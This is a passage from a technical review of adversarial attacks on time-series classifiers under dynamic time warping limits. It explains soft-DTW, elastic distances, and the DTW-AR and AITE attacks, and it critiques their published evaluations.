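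Separate warping never gives a larger distance than joint warping, so the same δ is a looser limit when channels are warped separately. Separate warping can also miss changes that matter. A hand moving in a circle produces two waves a quarter of a cycle apart, and delaying one by a quarter of a cycle can turn the circle into a straight line. Separate warping makes more sense when each sensor has its own variable delay. *Elastic Similarity and Distance Measures for Multivariate Time Series* (Shifaz, Pelletier and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods on 23 datasets, using DTW and several other elastic distances. On some datasets joint warping was more accurate for every distance tested, and on others separate warping was. Belkhouja and colleagues warp the channels together.

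### Why DTW is not a metric

A metric is a distance that is zero only between identical series, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning the direct distance from A to C is never longer than the distance through B. DTW is the same in both directions but fails the other two conditions.

Without a window, the DTW distance is zero whenever merging repeated neighbouring values makes two series identical. The original and the shifted copy both reduce to (0, 1, 2, 1, 0). A DTW distance of zero therefore does not show that an attack left the series unchanged or that the label is still correct.

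The triangle inequality fails for a wide peak, a narrow peak and a flat line:

- A = (0, 1, 1, 1, 0)
- B = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0)
- C = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

The distance from A to B is 0, because all three 1s in A can match the single 1 in B. The distance from B to C is 1. But the distance from A to C is 3, because each 1 in A has to match a 0, and 3 is more than the sum of the other two distances. This remains true if we take square roots, because √3 is still more than 1.

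An attack that changes a series in stages can run into this problem. Narrowing the peak moves the series a distance of 0 and then flattening it moves the series a distance of 1, but the final series is at a distance of 3 from the original. The distances between stages can therefore add up to less than the limit even when the final series exceeds it, so the attacker has to compare the final series with the original directly.

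### Computing DTW, and why FastDTW rarely helps

The cost matrix has T² cells, so comparing two series of 1,000 steps means filling a million cells. That is no problem when checking a finished attack, but an attack that recomputes DTW in each of 1,000 iterations fills a billion cells per series. Chao and colleagues note that a much faster exact algorithm is unlikely to exist if the strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, is true. A 10% window reduces the million cells in the example to about 191,000, because the program can skip the cells outside the window.

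Bounds that are quick to compute can also settle many cases without computing the matrix. If the squared Euclidean distance is within δ, so is DTW. If an underestimate of DTW exceeds δ, the series is outside the limit. Nearest-neighbour search programs use such underestimates to skip most comparisons. Chao and colleagues designed new underestimates that sped up these searches by 24.6% to 84.9% over the best earlier methods, across several elastic distances.

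Many researchers have instead used FastDTW, an approximation. It repeatedly halves the resolution of both series, finds a path for the coarsest versions, and refines this path at each higher resolution. The radius r sets how many cells around the projected path it searches.

Wu and Keogh found that FastDTW is slower in realistic uses than the exact algorithm with a suitable window. On UWaveGestureLibraryAll, exact DTW with the best window of 4% was faster than even the coarsest version of FastDTW. The exact algorithm took 45.6 milliseconds to align a four-minute song with a live performance, using 24,000 steps and a two-second window. FastDTW took 238.2 milliseconds with r = 10 and 350.9 with r = 40. FastDTW with r = 40 became faster only when the warping was unlimited and the series had at least about 400 steps. Wu and Keogh could not find a practical problem that needs unlimited warping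 of very long series.

The approximation can also be very poor. In one example built to make FastDTW fail, two series had an exact distance of 0.020, but FastDTW with r = 20 returned 31.24. Averaging had shrunk the main features of the series and left a small one that led the path in the wrong direction, which later refinements could not correct. This example doesn't show how often large errors occur. But Wu and Keogh asked another research group to rerun a gesture-recognition experiment, and replacing FastDTW with Wu and Keogh's code raised accuracy from 77.38% to 82.14% and made the experiment about 24 times as fast.

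FastDTW returns the total distance along a valid alignment path, so it can overestimate the DTW distance but never underestimate it. If the result is at most δ, the altered series is within an unwindowed DTW limit of δ. If the result is larger, the series may still be within the limit, and the exact algorithm is needed to check.

### Soft-DTW

A gradient attack uses the rate at which the distance changes as each value changes. While one path has the smallest total distance, the DTW gradient at step i is the sum of 2(xᵢ − yⱼ) over the pairs on that path that contain i. When a small change to the series gives another path a smaller total, the gradient jumps, and at an exact tie it may not exist. Cuturi and Blondel warn that these jumps are likely to hamper gradient descent.

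Soft-DTW, which they introduced as a loss function for training, replaces the minimum over paths with a smooth version:

soft-DTW(X, Y) = −γ · log Σ_P e^(−cost(P)/γ).

The sum covers every alignment path P, and γ > 0 sets the amount of smoothing. A program does not need to list the paths. It can fill in the same matrix as before, with the minimum in each cell replaced by

softmin(a, b, c) = −γ · log( e^(−a/γ) + e^(−b/γ) + e^(−c/γ) ).

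As γ approaches 0, soft-DTW approaches DTW.

The gradient is now an average over all paths, with more weight on the cheap ones:

∂ soft-DTW / ∂xᵢ = Σⱼ 2(xᵢ − yⱼ) · Aᵢⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is the total weight of the paths that contain the pair (i, j). If there were only two paths, with costs of 1 and 2, their weights at γ = 1 would be 73% and 27%. At γ = 0.1, the cheaper path would have more than 99.99% of the weight. When two paths swap places as the cheapest, their weights change gradually, so the gradient does not jump. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the matrix. The time is still proportional to T², and the program has to keep the whole matrix in memory.

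The smoothing has a side effect. Blondel and colleagues prove that, with squared differences and any γ > 0, the series with the lowest soft-DTW distance to an original is never the original itself. A series of two steps is enough to see why. Let the original be (0, 1) and γ = 1. Three paths are available: the diagonal and one detour on each side. Compared with itself, the original has a diagonal cost of 0 and two detours that cost 1 each, so soft-DTW is

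−log(1 + 2e⁻¹) = −0.55.

For the flatter series (0.2, 0.8), the squared differences along the diagonal add up to 0.08, but those along each detour now add up to only 0.72, and soft-DTW falls to −0.64. Moving the values closer together reduces the detour totals, and at first this lowers soft-DTW by more than the increase in the diagonal total raises it. An attack that uses soft-DTW as its penalty therefore favours a slightly flattened copy of the series. Flattening may be welcome on noisy data but could erase a sharp peak that identifies the class.

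The negative values also show that soft-DTW cannot replace DTW when checking a limit. Soft-DTW is never above DTW, but it can be lower by up to γ times the logarithm of the number of paths. At γ = 1, this gap can reach 9.1 for seven steps and about 172 for 100 steps. A series with a soft-DTW distance below δ could have a DTW distance far above δ, so the attacker should search with soft-DTW and check the result with exact DTW.

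Blondel and colleagues correct the bias by subtracting each series' distance to itself:

D(X, Y) = soft-DTW(X, Y) − ½ · soft-DTW(X, X) − ½ · soft-DTW(Y, Y).

In the example, D is 0 for the original and about 0.07 for the flatter series, which restores the right order. For absolute differences on univariate data, they prove that D is zero for identical series and positive otherwise. For squared differences, they prove only that the gradient of D is zero at the original. They conjecture that D is never negative, and numerical tests support this. In nearest-neighbour classification, D matched or beat soft-DTW on 87% of the datasets they compared, and soft-DTW matched or beat D on 53%, counting results within 1% as a match.

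Belkhouja and colleagues start with an attack that adds uncorrected soft-DTW to a Carlini-Wagner loss, but they find it too slow and replace soft-DTW with the distance along a randomly chosen alignment path.

### Distances that charge for warping

DTW has no separate penalty for warping. A longer path has more pairs, but a pair adds to the DTW distance only when its values differ. Weighted DTW multiplies each pair's contribution by a factor that grows as the pair gets farther from the diagonal, but a pair of equal values still contributes zero.

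Herrmann and Webb instead add a fixed penalty, ω, for every move that is not diagonal, and call the result amerced DTW. When ω is below 2, their example with the moved −1 gives a distance of 2ω from S to T and 4ω from S to U, so U is now further from S than T is. The right size of ω depends on the scale of the data. They choose it by cross-validation from a range up to the average squared Euclidean distance between training series.

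Edit-based distances treat an off-diagonal move as inserting or deleting a value:

- **Edit distance with real penalty (ERP)** charges the difference between the deleted value and a fixed gap value, g.
- **Edit distance on real sequences (EDR)** charges 1 for each deletion. Matching two values is free if they differ by no more than a set tolerance and costs 1 otherwise.
- **Move-split-merge (MSM)** charges at least a constant, c. The charge is higher if the value lies outside the range between its predecessor and the current value of the other series.
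- **Time warp edit distance (TWED)** charges a penalty, λ, plus the change from the preceding value and the time between them. It also charges for matching values at different times.

The next table shows the results of most of these measures for the two altered copies, using absolute differences for ERP and MSM. The units differ, so only the order within each row is meaningful.

| Distance | Setting | Shifted copy | Jittered copy |
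|---|---|---|---|
| DTW | None | 0 | 1.75 |
| Amerced DTW | ω = 1 | 2 | 1.75 |
| ERP | g = 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| EDR | Tolerance 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| MSM | c = 1 | 2 | 3.5 |

Whether an elastic distance puts the shifted copy or the jittered copy closer depends on its settings. Amerced DTW puts the shifted copy closer only if ω is below 0.875, and MSM does so only if c is below 1.75. EDR gives the jittered copy a distance of zero because every change is within the tolerance, which would help an attacker who uses small pointwise changes. These settings determine how much delay is equivalent to a given amount of noise, so a tester should choose them using examples of delay and noise that leave the class unchanged.

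ERP penalizes a deleted value by its difference from the gap value g and adds no penalty for the warping itself. With g = 0, adding or removing zeros doesn't change the distance, so the shifted copy is at distance zero. The gap value restores the triangle inequality, as *Early Abandoning and Pruning for Elastic Distances including Dynamic Time Warping* notes, but only with absolute differences. Shifaz and colleagues and Chao and colleagues both print the formula with squares. In that version, the one-value series 0, 1 and 2 violate the inequality, because the distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2.

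MSM and TWED are both metrics that charge for warping. In the definition by Marteau (2008), in *Time Warp Edit Distance*, matching step i with step j in evenly sampled series costs

|xᵢ − yⱼ| + |xᵢ₋₁ − yⱼ₋₁| + 2ν · |i − j|.

The stiffness, ν, penalizes a long delay more than a short one, even when the values match perfectly. Marteau proves that the distance never falls when ν or λ rises, so a higher ν means less freedom to warp. Shifaz and colleagues describe ν as having the opposite effect, and their simplified formula adds 2ν for every match, so even two identical series would be a positive distance apart. The pseudo-code in *The Great Time Series Classification Bake Off* (2016) keeps the factor |i − j| and is a safer starting point, although it squares the differences in value.

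Until recently, there were few smooth elastic penalties for gradient attacks other than soft-DTW. Holder and Bagnall have now produced soft-MSM, a smooth version of MSM. They smoothed both the minimum and the penalty for an off-diagonal move, which switches abruptly between cases in the original. On 112 UCR datasets, soft-MSM gave significantly better clustering and nearest-centroid classification than the soft-DTW alternatives. They did not test it in an attack, but its gradient could replace soft-DTW's in one, which would penalize every warping move.

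## Building an attack under a time-warping limit

### Attacks on the DTW nearest-neighbour classifier

Early work on elastic distances and adversarial attacks took the DTW nearest-neighbour classifier as its target. Oregi, Del Ser and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial sample crafting for time series classification with elastic similarity measures*, proposed several attacks on it, and Oregi (2020), in *Advances on Time Series Analysis using Elastic Measures of Similarity*, describes the method in full. Because the classifier has no useful gradient, the attacks use a smoothed version in which every training series votes. The probability of label k is

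P(k | X) = (sum of e^(−DTW(X, Xₙ)²) over training series Xₙ with label k) / (the same sum over all training series).

DTW here includes the square root, so DTW² is the sum of squared differences along the best path. The formula printed in the thesis also divides by the number of training series. The experiments use 60 training series, so this division would limit every label's probability to at most 1/60. A reimplementation of the attack should therefore leave it out.

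The thesis describes three attacks:

- **DTW-FG** takes one step against the gradient of the original label's probability. The step has Euclidean length ε.
- **DTW-IFG** covers at most the same length in 25 smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.
- **DTW-BIO** uses no gradient. An evolutionary search looks for perturbations that give both a small DTW distance to the original and a low probability for the original label.

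Oregi sets ε to 4 and presents it as a DTW limit for the two gradient attacks. The attacks respect this limit because they bound the Euclidean distance, and the DTW distance with a square root is never larger than that. But this makes them ordinary ℓ2 attacks on a DTW classifier, so they cannot reach a delayed series whose DTW distance from the original is 0 but whose Euclidean distance is 5. Only DTW-BIO can use the extra freedom that DTW allows. Belkhouja and colleagues write that this earlier work proposes no attack based on an elastic distance, which is fair for the gradient attacks but not for DTW-BIO.

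Oregi tested the attacks on Synthetic Control, a simulated dataset with six classes and 60 steps per series. She split its 300 test series into five equal parts, used four to build separate classifiers, and altered the series in the fifth. The table shows the average percentage of altered series that fooled the classifier they were made for, and the average percentage that fooled classifiers built from other training series.

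| Attack | Same classifier | Other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| DTW-FG | 89.8 | 70.1 |
| DTW-IFG | 99.2 | 67.9 |
| DTW-BIO | 100.0 | 30.8 |

Oregi suggests that DTW-BIO transfers badly because it overfits to one training set. Another likely reason is the size of the change. DTW-BIO used the solution that only just brought the original label's probability below 1/6, out of those it found, while DTW-FG always made a change of length 4. Over 60 steps, that is 0.52 per step, or about half a standard deviation if the series are z-normalised, as the plots suggest. A z-normalised series of 60 steps has a Euclidean length of 7.7, so the change is about half as long as the series itself. A change that large could well alter the series' class, although the thesis calls the differences from the original almost negligible.

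DTW-BIO also takes a lot of computation. Each of its 10,000 evaluations computes the DTW distance to the original and to all 60 training series, so attacking one series takes 610,000 DTW computations. *Deep learning for time series classification* (2020) also objects that the evidence comes from a single simulated dataset and that the nearest-neighbour classifier was no longer state of the art.

### From soft-DTW to one fixed path

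Belkhouja and colleagues instead attack neural networks and use DTW to measure the change. Their attack, DTW-AR (Dynamic Time Warping for Adversarial Robustness), is white-box and targeted. It minimises the sum of a label loss and a distance loss. The label loss, L_label, is the Carlini-Wagner function f from earlier, with κ set to 5. Once the target label's score leads by 5, the label loss stays constant, so only the distance loss changes the series.

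The direct version of the attack uses soft-DTW as the distance loss:

L(X′) = L_label(X′) + soft-DTW(X, X′).

Belkhouja and colleagues call this CW-SDTW and give two reasons for abandoning it. First, it has to fill a whole cost matrix in every iteration, which means 164,025 cells for Heartbeat, a dataset whose series have 405 steps and 61 channels. Second, it produces only one adversarial example per series, and they wanted many for adversarial training. The second reason is weaker, because an attacker could get different results by starting from different random points.

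Another problem is that a search on DTW behaves at first like a Euclidean attack. It starts at X′ = X, where the distance along the diagonal path is zero. While the changes are small compared with the differences between neighbouring values, leaving the diagonal gives a larger distance than staying on it. The DTW distance then equals the squared Euclidean distance, and its gradient does not steer the search towards delaying any part of the series. Soft-DTW gives other paths some weight, but at a small γ the diagonal still has most of it.

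DTW-AR avoids this by choosing the path in advance. It draws a random alignment path P and measures the distance only along that path:

dist_P(X, X′) = sum of d(xᵢ, x′ⱼ) over all pairs (i, j) in P.

A path through a 405-step matrix has at most 809 pairs, about a two-hundredth of the number of cells. The distance loss has two weights, α₁ and α₂:

L_DTW(X′, P) = α₁ · dist_P(X, X′) − α₂ · dist_diag(X, X′).

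The second term is the distance along the diagonal. Subtracting it rewards the attack for moving away from the original in the Euclidean sense, so that it finds examples a pointwise attack would miss. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Draw a random path P and set X′ = X.
2. Compute L_label(X′) + L_DTW(X′, P) and its gradient.
3. Move X′ against the gradient with a learning rate of 0.01.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 5,000 times.
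5. Return the version of X′ that had the lowest distance loss.

Step 5, as described, does not require the returned series to have the target label, so an implementation should choose only among the versions that have that label.

The random path also has to stay near the diagonal. A path through a corner of the matrix matches a few steps of one series with many steps of the other. Belkhouja and colleagues plot an example where such a path produced a series that no longer resembled the original, so they exclude the cells near the two off-diagonal corners. A warping window of w steps would also keep the path out of these corners and would be easier to report. The attacker could then check the result using DTW with the same window.

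Choosing the path also lets the attacker decide how the timing changes. If gestures in a dataset often start late, the attacker can choose a path that delays the start instead of relying on the search to find one.

### Testing the theory of the fixed path

Belkhouja and colleagues claim that the path distance is never smaller than the DTW distance, which is true of any alignment path. So if the path distance is at most δ, the DTW distance is too. When DTW is restricted to a window, this holds only if the path P lies inside the window.

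The other claim is that minimising the distance along a random path is equivalent to minimising DTW, so that P becomes the best path and the two distances are equal. A series of two steps is enough to refute it. Take X = (0, 1), squared differences and the path (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2). For an altered series (a, b), the path distance is

(0 − a)² + (1 − a)² + (1 − b)².

This is smallest at a = 0.5 and b = 1, where it equals 0.5. But the diagonal path between the series (0, 1) and (0.5, 1) has a total of only 0.25, so the DTW distance is 0.25 and P is not the best path. Minimising DTW itself would have returned the original series, with a distance of 0.

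The published proof assumes that minimising the sum means minimising each term separately. The terms can't all be minimised at once here, because *a* appears in two of them, and one is smallest at *a* = 0 and the other at *a* = 1.

The same reasoning gives an exact description of what a fixed path does. Let nⱼ be the number of steps of X that the path matches with step j of X′, and let mⱼ be the mean of their values. With squared differences,

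dist_P(X, X′) = Σⱼ nⱼ · (x′ⱼ − mⱼ)² + R,

where R is the sum of squared differences between the matched values of X and their means. The series M = (m₁, …, m_T) is a warped copy of X. For a given path, R is fixed, so limiting the path distance amounts to limiting a weighted Euclidean distance from M.

In the two-step example, M is (0.5, 1) and R is 0.5. No series can meet a limit of δ = 0.4 along this path, even though X itself has a DTW distance of 0. A better case is the series from the previous section, (0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0), with the path

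(1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2), (4, 3), (5, 4), (6, 5), (7, 6), (7, 7).

Here M is (0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0), the copy with the peak one step earlier, and R is 0. Starting from M, the attacker can use all of δ to fool the classifier.

R is generally small when the path matches each altered step with nearly equal values, as on a smooth, densely sampled heartbeat trace. This may explain why the claim looked right in an experiment on ECG200, a heartbeat dataset. Belkhouja and colleagues measured how far apart the random path and the best path were in the cost matrix, and the gap shrank towards zero as the attack ran. The result supports using the fixed path as an approximation on that dataset, but an attacker still needs to compute exact DTW to know the true distance.

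The formula also provides a way to enforce δ, which the published algorithm doesn't take as an input. If the path distance exceeds δ and R is below δ, the attacker can pull X′ towards M by multiplying every difference x′ⱼ − mⱼ by

√( (δ − R) / (dist_P(X, X′) − R) ).

The path distance is then exactly δ, and the DTW distance is at most δ. Doing this after every gradient step would turn the attack into a form of PGD.

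### Equal weights remove the limit

The bound applies only to the path distance, not to the loss that DTW-AR minimises. Belkhouja and colleagues set both α₁ and α₂ to 0.5 in the attack experiments. Each cell that the random path shares with the diagonal then enters the loss once with a weight of +0.5 and once with −0.5, so its cost cancels.

In the shifted-peak example, the path matches the last altered value only with the last original value, in the shared cell (7, 7). The attack can therefore change this value by any amount without affecting the distance loss, even though changing it from 0 to 10 raises the squared DTW distance from 0 to 100. Every path starts at (1, 1) and ends at (T, T), so there are always at least two shared cells, and a path close to the diagonal can have many more.

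Cells off the diagonal can cause trouble too. Let v be the second altered value in the same example. The random path matches it with the third original value, 1, and the diagonal matches it with the second, 0. With squared differences, its contribution to the loss is

0.5 · (1 − v)² − 0.5 · (0 − v)² = 0.5 − v.

This keeps falling as v rises, so the "distance" loss pushes v further from the original. The experiments appear to have used unsquared differences, which are less extreme. The contribution then falls until v = 1 and stays at −0.5 for any higher value, so above 1 the loss no longer pushes v up or pulls it back.

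The main limit on the attack in these directions is that the label loss has no further effect once the target label leads by 5. Setting α₂ to 0 restores the bound. A small positive α₂ keeps some of the intended push away from the diagonal, but it overshoots. With squared differences and α₁ = 1, the best v in the example is 1.11 when α₂ = 0.1 and 2 when α₂ = 0.5.

Belkhouja and colleagues found that examples made with α₂ above 0 fooled networks trained on pointwise attacks more often than examples made with α₂ = 0 did. They attribute this to blind spots that Euclidean attacks cannot reach. But a positive α₂ also weakens the limit on the size of the change, and larger changes would fool more networks anyway. Comparing the two settings with the exact DTW distance held equal would separate these explanations.

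### Success rates, diversity and run time

DTW-AR reached the chosen label for every series in the five main datasets when it attacked the convolutional network whose gradients it used. This mainly shows that the optimiser works, because δ was not enforced, and an attack that can change a series without limit should be able to reach almost any label.

Belkhouja and colleagues also tested the altered series on networks that the attack had never queried. The next table shows the results for an LSTM and a transformer. "Clean" is the percentage of unaltered series that the network labelled correctly, "Success" is the percentage of altered series that the network gave the chosen label, and "After PGD" is the success rate against the same kind of network after adversarial training with PGD.

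| Dataset | LSTM: clean | Success | After PGD | Transformer: clean | Success | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 26 | 97 | 93 | 22 | 95 | 95 |
| Epilepsy | 61 | 89 | 75 | 61 | 85 | 65 |
| ERing | 74 | 98 | 91 | 38 | 73 | 69 |
| Heartbeat | 73 | 65 | 55 | 71 | 91 | 85 |
| RacketSports | 86 | 91 | 85 | 66 | 73 | 66 |

The AtrialFibrillation results provide almost no evidence about robustness. The dataset has three classes, so random guessing would be right about 33% of the time, and the convolutional network in the white-box test was right on only 40% of the clean test series (6 of 15). On Heartbeat, which has two classes, the LSTM mislabelled 27% of series before the attack. Starting only from correctly labelled series would remove this problem.

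The LSTM on RacketSports is the most convincing case, with a clean accuracy of 86% and an attack success of 91%. But such a high rate of targeted transfer may mean that the series changed a lot. If a badminton stroke has been altered until two unrelated networks both classify it as a squash stroke, it may really look like one. The paper doesn't give the exact DTW distances of the successful examples, so we can't tell how much they changed.

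The comparison with pointwise attacks is uneven as well. Belkhouja and colleagues kept ε below 1 for FGSM and PGD, partly because larger changes might alter the true label, but DTW-AR had no such limit. They also report that on WISDM, an activity dataset, FGSM and PGD need an ε of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of series. The networks in the "After PGD" columns were trained only on changes with ε below 1, so their weakness against DTW-AR could come from the size of its changes instead of its warping.

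Even a fair comparison at the same δ would favour DTW, because every series within the squared Euclidean limit is also within the DTW limit. A higher success rate therefore does not show that DTW measures similarity better. That depends on whether the additional series it allows keep their labels, which must be checked separately.

DTW-AR performed about equally well whether the distance warped the channels separately or together. It also fooled networks trained on CW-SDTW examples. On the full collection of multivariate datasets, its success rate was 50% or less in some cases, but FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner did no better there.

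To test for diversity, Belkhouja and colleagues attacked the same series along several random paths and counted the results that differed from all the others by more than a threshold. At the strictest threshold, 0.1, 87% to 93% of the results counted as different by Euclidean distance and 96% to 98% by DTW. These thresholds are tiny for long series. A Heartbeat series has 24,705 values, so two copies that differ by 0.001 in every value are a Euclidean distance of 0.16 apart and count as different. The test shows that the attack doesn't return exact duplicates, but it doesn't show that the examples represent different kinds of timing change, or that random starts with Carlini-Wagner would have produced less variety.

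Per iteration, DTW-AR was orders of magnitude faster than computing an exact DTW path or using FastDTW. But the Carlini-Wagner attack with Euclidean distance was faster than DTW-AR. The slowest average in the published timings is 28.3 minutes for one series. Belkhouja and colleagues plan to improve their implementation.

They did not run an attack with exact DTW, arguing that it isn't differentiable. Oregi and colleagues had already got around this by taking the gradient along the current best path. An attacker could also recompute that path only every 50 iterations, and so fill 100 matrices instead of 5,000.

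For a robustness test with a stated limit, these findings suggest changing the procedure:

1. Fix δ and the warping window before the attack, using the training data.
2. Run the search along several random paths inside the window, and along the diagonal, with α₂ = 0.
3. Compute exact DTW for each result, and count only those that have the wrong label and a distance of at most δ.
4. Report success over a range of δ values.

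Including the diagonal protects against an unlucky draw of random paths, because R is zero on the diagonal. Step 3 matters even when the attack code comes from another paper. Liu and colleagues, who use DTW-AR to test anomaly detectors, define their attacker by an explicit DTW limit, but the published algorithm does not enforce a limit by itself.

### Editing the timing of a pen stroke

DTW-AR can change both the timing and the values of a series. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* instead adds and removes points. Its attack, AITE (adversarial iterative temporal editing), works on handwriting recorded as a sequence of pen positions. Each round has three steps:

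1. **Score the points.** Grad-CAM, an explanation method, estimates how strongly each part of the stroke supports the original label. It takes the outputs of a convolutional layer, weights each channel by the average gradient of the label's raw score, and adds the channels up. AITE stretches the result to the length of the series, which gives one score per point.
2. **Insert a point** halfway between the two neighbouring points with the lowest average score.
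3. **Delete the point** with the highest score. AITE never deletes the first or last point, or the one it has just inserted.

The length of the series stays the same, but all points between the insertion and the deletion move by one step. AITE is an untargeted attack, so it repeats the rounds until the classifier gives any wrong label or until a set number of rounds have run.

AITE sets no DTW limit, but DTW explains why its edits can be small. An alignment path can match the inserted point with either of its neighbours, and the deleted point with a neighbour that is still there. All other points match their own copies at no cost. If g is the gap between the two points around the insertion, and h is the distance from the deleted point to its closer neighbour, one round changes the series by a squared DTW distance of at most

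g²/4 + h².

Suppose a character has 50 points spaced 0.08 apart. One round then has a DTW cost of at most 0.008. If the round shifts 30 points by one step, the squared Euclidean distance is about 0.19, or 24 times that maximum. FGSM at ε = 0.1 changes the same character's 100 values by a squared Euclidean distance of 1.

The total squared distance under DTW rises faster when the deletions are close together. Removing five neighbouring points from a straight stroke forces the middle one to match a point three gaps away, and the five deletions together add 19h² instead of 5h². On a curve, they also replace the bend with a straight jump in the classifier's input. Repeated edits can also shift part of the series by many steps. Unlimited DTW can still match the shifted points, but with a warping window of five steps it can't match points that have moved by six, so the window limits the attack.

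The researchers made all the altered characters with a convolutional surrogate, then tried them once on three other networks. They used three parts of the Unipen collection (digits, capitals and lower-case letters) and CASIA, a set of Chinese characters with 3,755 classes. Before the attacks, accuracy was between 94.8% and 98.9%. The table gives accuracy after three attacks, in this order: Carlini-Wagner, a smoothed-gradient attack, and AITE. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The smoothed-gradient attack is a version of BIM that averages the gradient over neighbouring time steps and carries momentum from one iteration to the next.

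| Dataset | Surrogate | Other convolutional | Recurrent | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.7 / 67.5 / 25.5 | 93.9 / 71.2 / 58.2 | 98.2 / 80.6 / 70.2 | 97.1 / 83.3 / 68.8 |
| Capitals | 4.1 / 67.7 / 15.0 | 95.6 / 73.5 / 61.8 | 97.1 / 78.8 / 60.3 | 93.4 / 75.9 / 65.0 |
| Lower case | 6.0 / 55.6 / 18.4 | 96.9 / 68.9 / 70.5 | 96.1 / 76.7 / 59.7 | 93.8 / 73.4 / 62.0 |
| CASIA | 0.7 / 85.3 / 29.2 | 74.4 / 89.9 / 52.5 | 90.5 / 94.2 / 53.6 | 93.0 / 93.5 / 47.9 |

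Carlini-Wagner was by far the strongest attack on the surrogate, but most of its changes had no effect on other networks. AITE transferred better than both rivals in 11 of the 12 tests. Carlini-Wagner was run with κ at 0, so it looked for the smallest change that would fool the surrogate, and poor transfer was to be expected. A higher κ would have made the comparison fairer. But AITE also stops at the first wrong label, so a larger margin on the surrogate does not explain its advantage.

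The CASIA results probably exaggerate the difference between AITE and the smoothed-gradient attack, because the researchers reduced the latter's ε from 0.1 to 0.03 on this dataset, while AITE has no equivalent budget. The table also doesn't support their suggestion that AITE transfers best between convolutional networks. On CASIA, AITE did the most damage to the transformer, and on lower-case letters the other convolutional network was the hardest of the three to fool.

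The choice of which points to edit affects how well the attack works. When the researchers chose points by the size of the loss gradient instead of the Grad-CAM score, accuracy on digits rose from 25.5% to 64.6% for the surrogate and from 70.2% to 88.8% for the recurrent network. These edits also left the characters looking more like the originals, because they were spread more evenly along the stroke. AITE's own edits tend to cluster where the stroke carries most evidence for its label, so part of its strength may come from removing features that a human reader also needs. A useful control would be to make the same number of random edits, equally clustered.

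To measure visible change, the researchers drew each character as a 64 × 64 pixel image and compared it with the original using SSIM, a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical images.

| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner | AITE |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Capitals | 0.725 | 0.808 |
| Lower case | 0.775 | 0.809 |
| CASIA | 0.812 | 0.618 |

AITE kept capitals and lower-case letters closer to the originals, but Carlini-Wagner did slightly better on digits and much better on Chinese characters. On CASIA, AITE scored only a little above the other additive attacks, which scored between 0.56 and 0.60. An image comparison suits handwriting because people read the finished shape, not the speed of the pen. But SSIM does not measure whether a character is still readable. Losing one short stroke may barely change the score and still turn one Chinese character into another. The researchers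 did not have people judge the results, and they list this as future work.

In some cases, one insertion and one deletion were enough to change the label, and the characters looked nearly identical to the originals. These cases are the clearest evidence that a recognition network can depend on timing that a reader never sees. AITE tended to get a 2 classified as a 4, while the pointwise attacks PGD and Carlini-Wagner got it classified as a 7. The digits 1 and 5 were the hardest for AITE to attack, and 6, 8 and 9 were the easiest.

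A tester can easily add a DTW limit to AITE by computing the distance after each round and rejecting any edit that raises it above δ. With 50 points, the cost matrix has only 2,500 cells. Repeating the test after resampling the pen path at equal distances is also useful, because it removes most of the effect of inserting midpoints and deleting points from straight sections, neither of which changes the drawn line. Attacks that still succeed do so mainly by cutting off bends, and the characters they produce are the ones that most need a human check.

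## Checking that an adversarial series is still realistic

A realistic adversarial series still belongs to its original class and could have come from the same sensor and underlying process. Many attack papers check neither condition. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* warns that the usual perturbations may not suit every kind of series. Belkhouja (2024), in *New Directions in Robust Time-Series Machine Learning*, calls assessing similarity the key challenge in making valid adversarial series. DTW is one way to assess it, but it works only if a small DTW distance usually means that the label is unchanged.

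### Do DTW neighbourhoods follow the classes?

Belkhouja and colleagues argue that they do. Their main visual evidence comes from multidimensional scaling, which draws each series as a point so that distances on the page match those between series as closely as possible. For Synthetic Control, the simulated dataset that Oregi also used, the classes form tighter groups with DTW than with Euclidean distance.

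Synthetic Control suits DTW unusually well because two of its six classes contain a sudden jump, up or down, at a time that varies from series to series. DTW can line up these jumps, unlike the Euclidean distance. The paper also has plots for Plane, a dataset of aircraft outlines, but only for the ℓ∞ norm and the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), and the classes overlap in both. Without a DTW plot for Plane, we can't tell whether DTW would separate the classes better.

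A two-dimensional scaling plot cannot reproduce every distance in a large dataset, and Belkhouja and colleagues don't report how much their plots distort those distances. The plots also show only the original series, not the new ones an attack produces, which may look like neither class.

Euclidean distance did better than DTW in a broader comparison. *A Benchmark Study on Time Series Clustering* (2020) grouped the series in each of 112 UCR datasets without using their labels, then measured how well the groups matched the true classes. With density peaks, an algorithm that builds groups around crowded regions, Euclidean distance gave the better match on 45 datasets and DTW on 31. This result covers only one algorithm, and a different warping window might have changed the count, but it shows that the Synthetic Control plot is not typical of the archive.

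Nearest-neighbour accuracy is a more direct test, because it measures how often the closest series has the same label. Belkhouja and colleagues report it for the five datasets in their main experiments, using DTW with a warping window. They use the figures to argue for using neural networks, but the figures also help show how well DTW works as a test of similarity.

| Dataset | Nearest neighbour with DTW, accuracy (%) | Convolutional network, accuracy (%) |
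|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 38 | 40 |
| Epilepsy | 56 | 95 |
| ERing | 85 | 94 |
| Heartbeat | 63 | 70 |
| RacketSports | 75 | 86 |

On several of the datasets in the table, being close under DTW is weak evidence of a shared label. On RacketSports, for example, the closest training series belongs to the wrong class for a quarter of the test series. The Epilepsy figure is so low that it may reflect a fault in the implementation, and someone should rerun it before relying on it. The table has no Euclidean column, so it doesn't show which distance is better.

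In the WISDM dataset, some series from different classes are at most 2 apart in Euclidean distance, and 2 is also the smallest ε at which FGSM and PGD usually succeeded there. Belkhouja and colleagues conclude that Euclidean attacks can push a series into another class.

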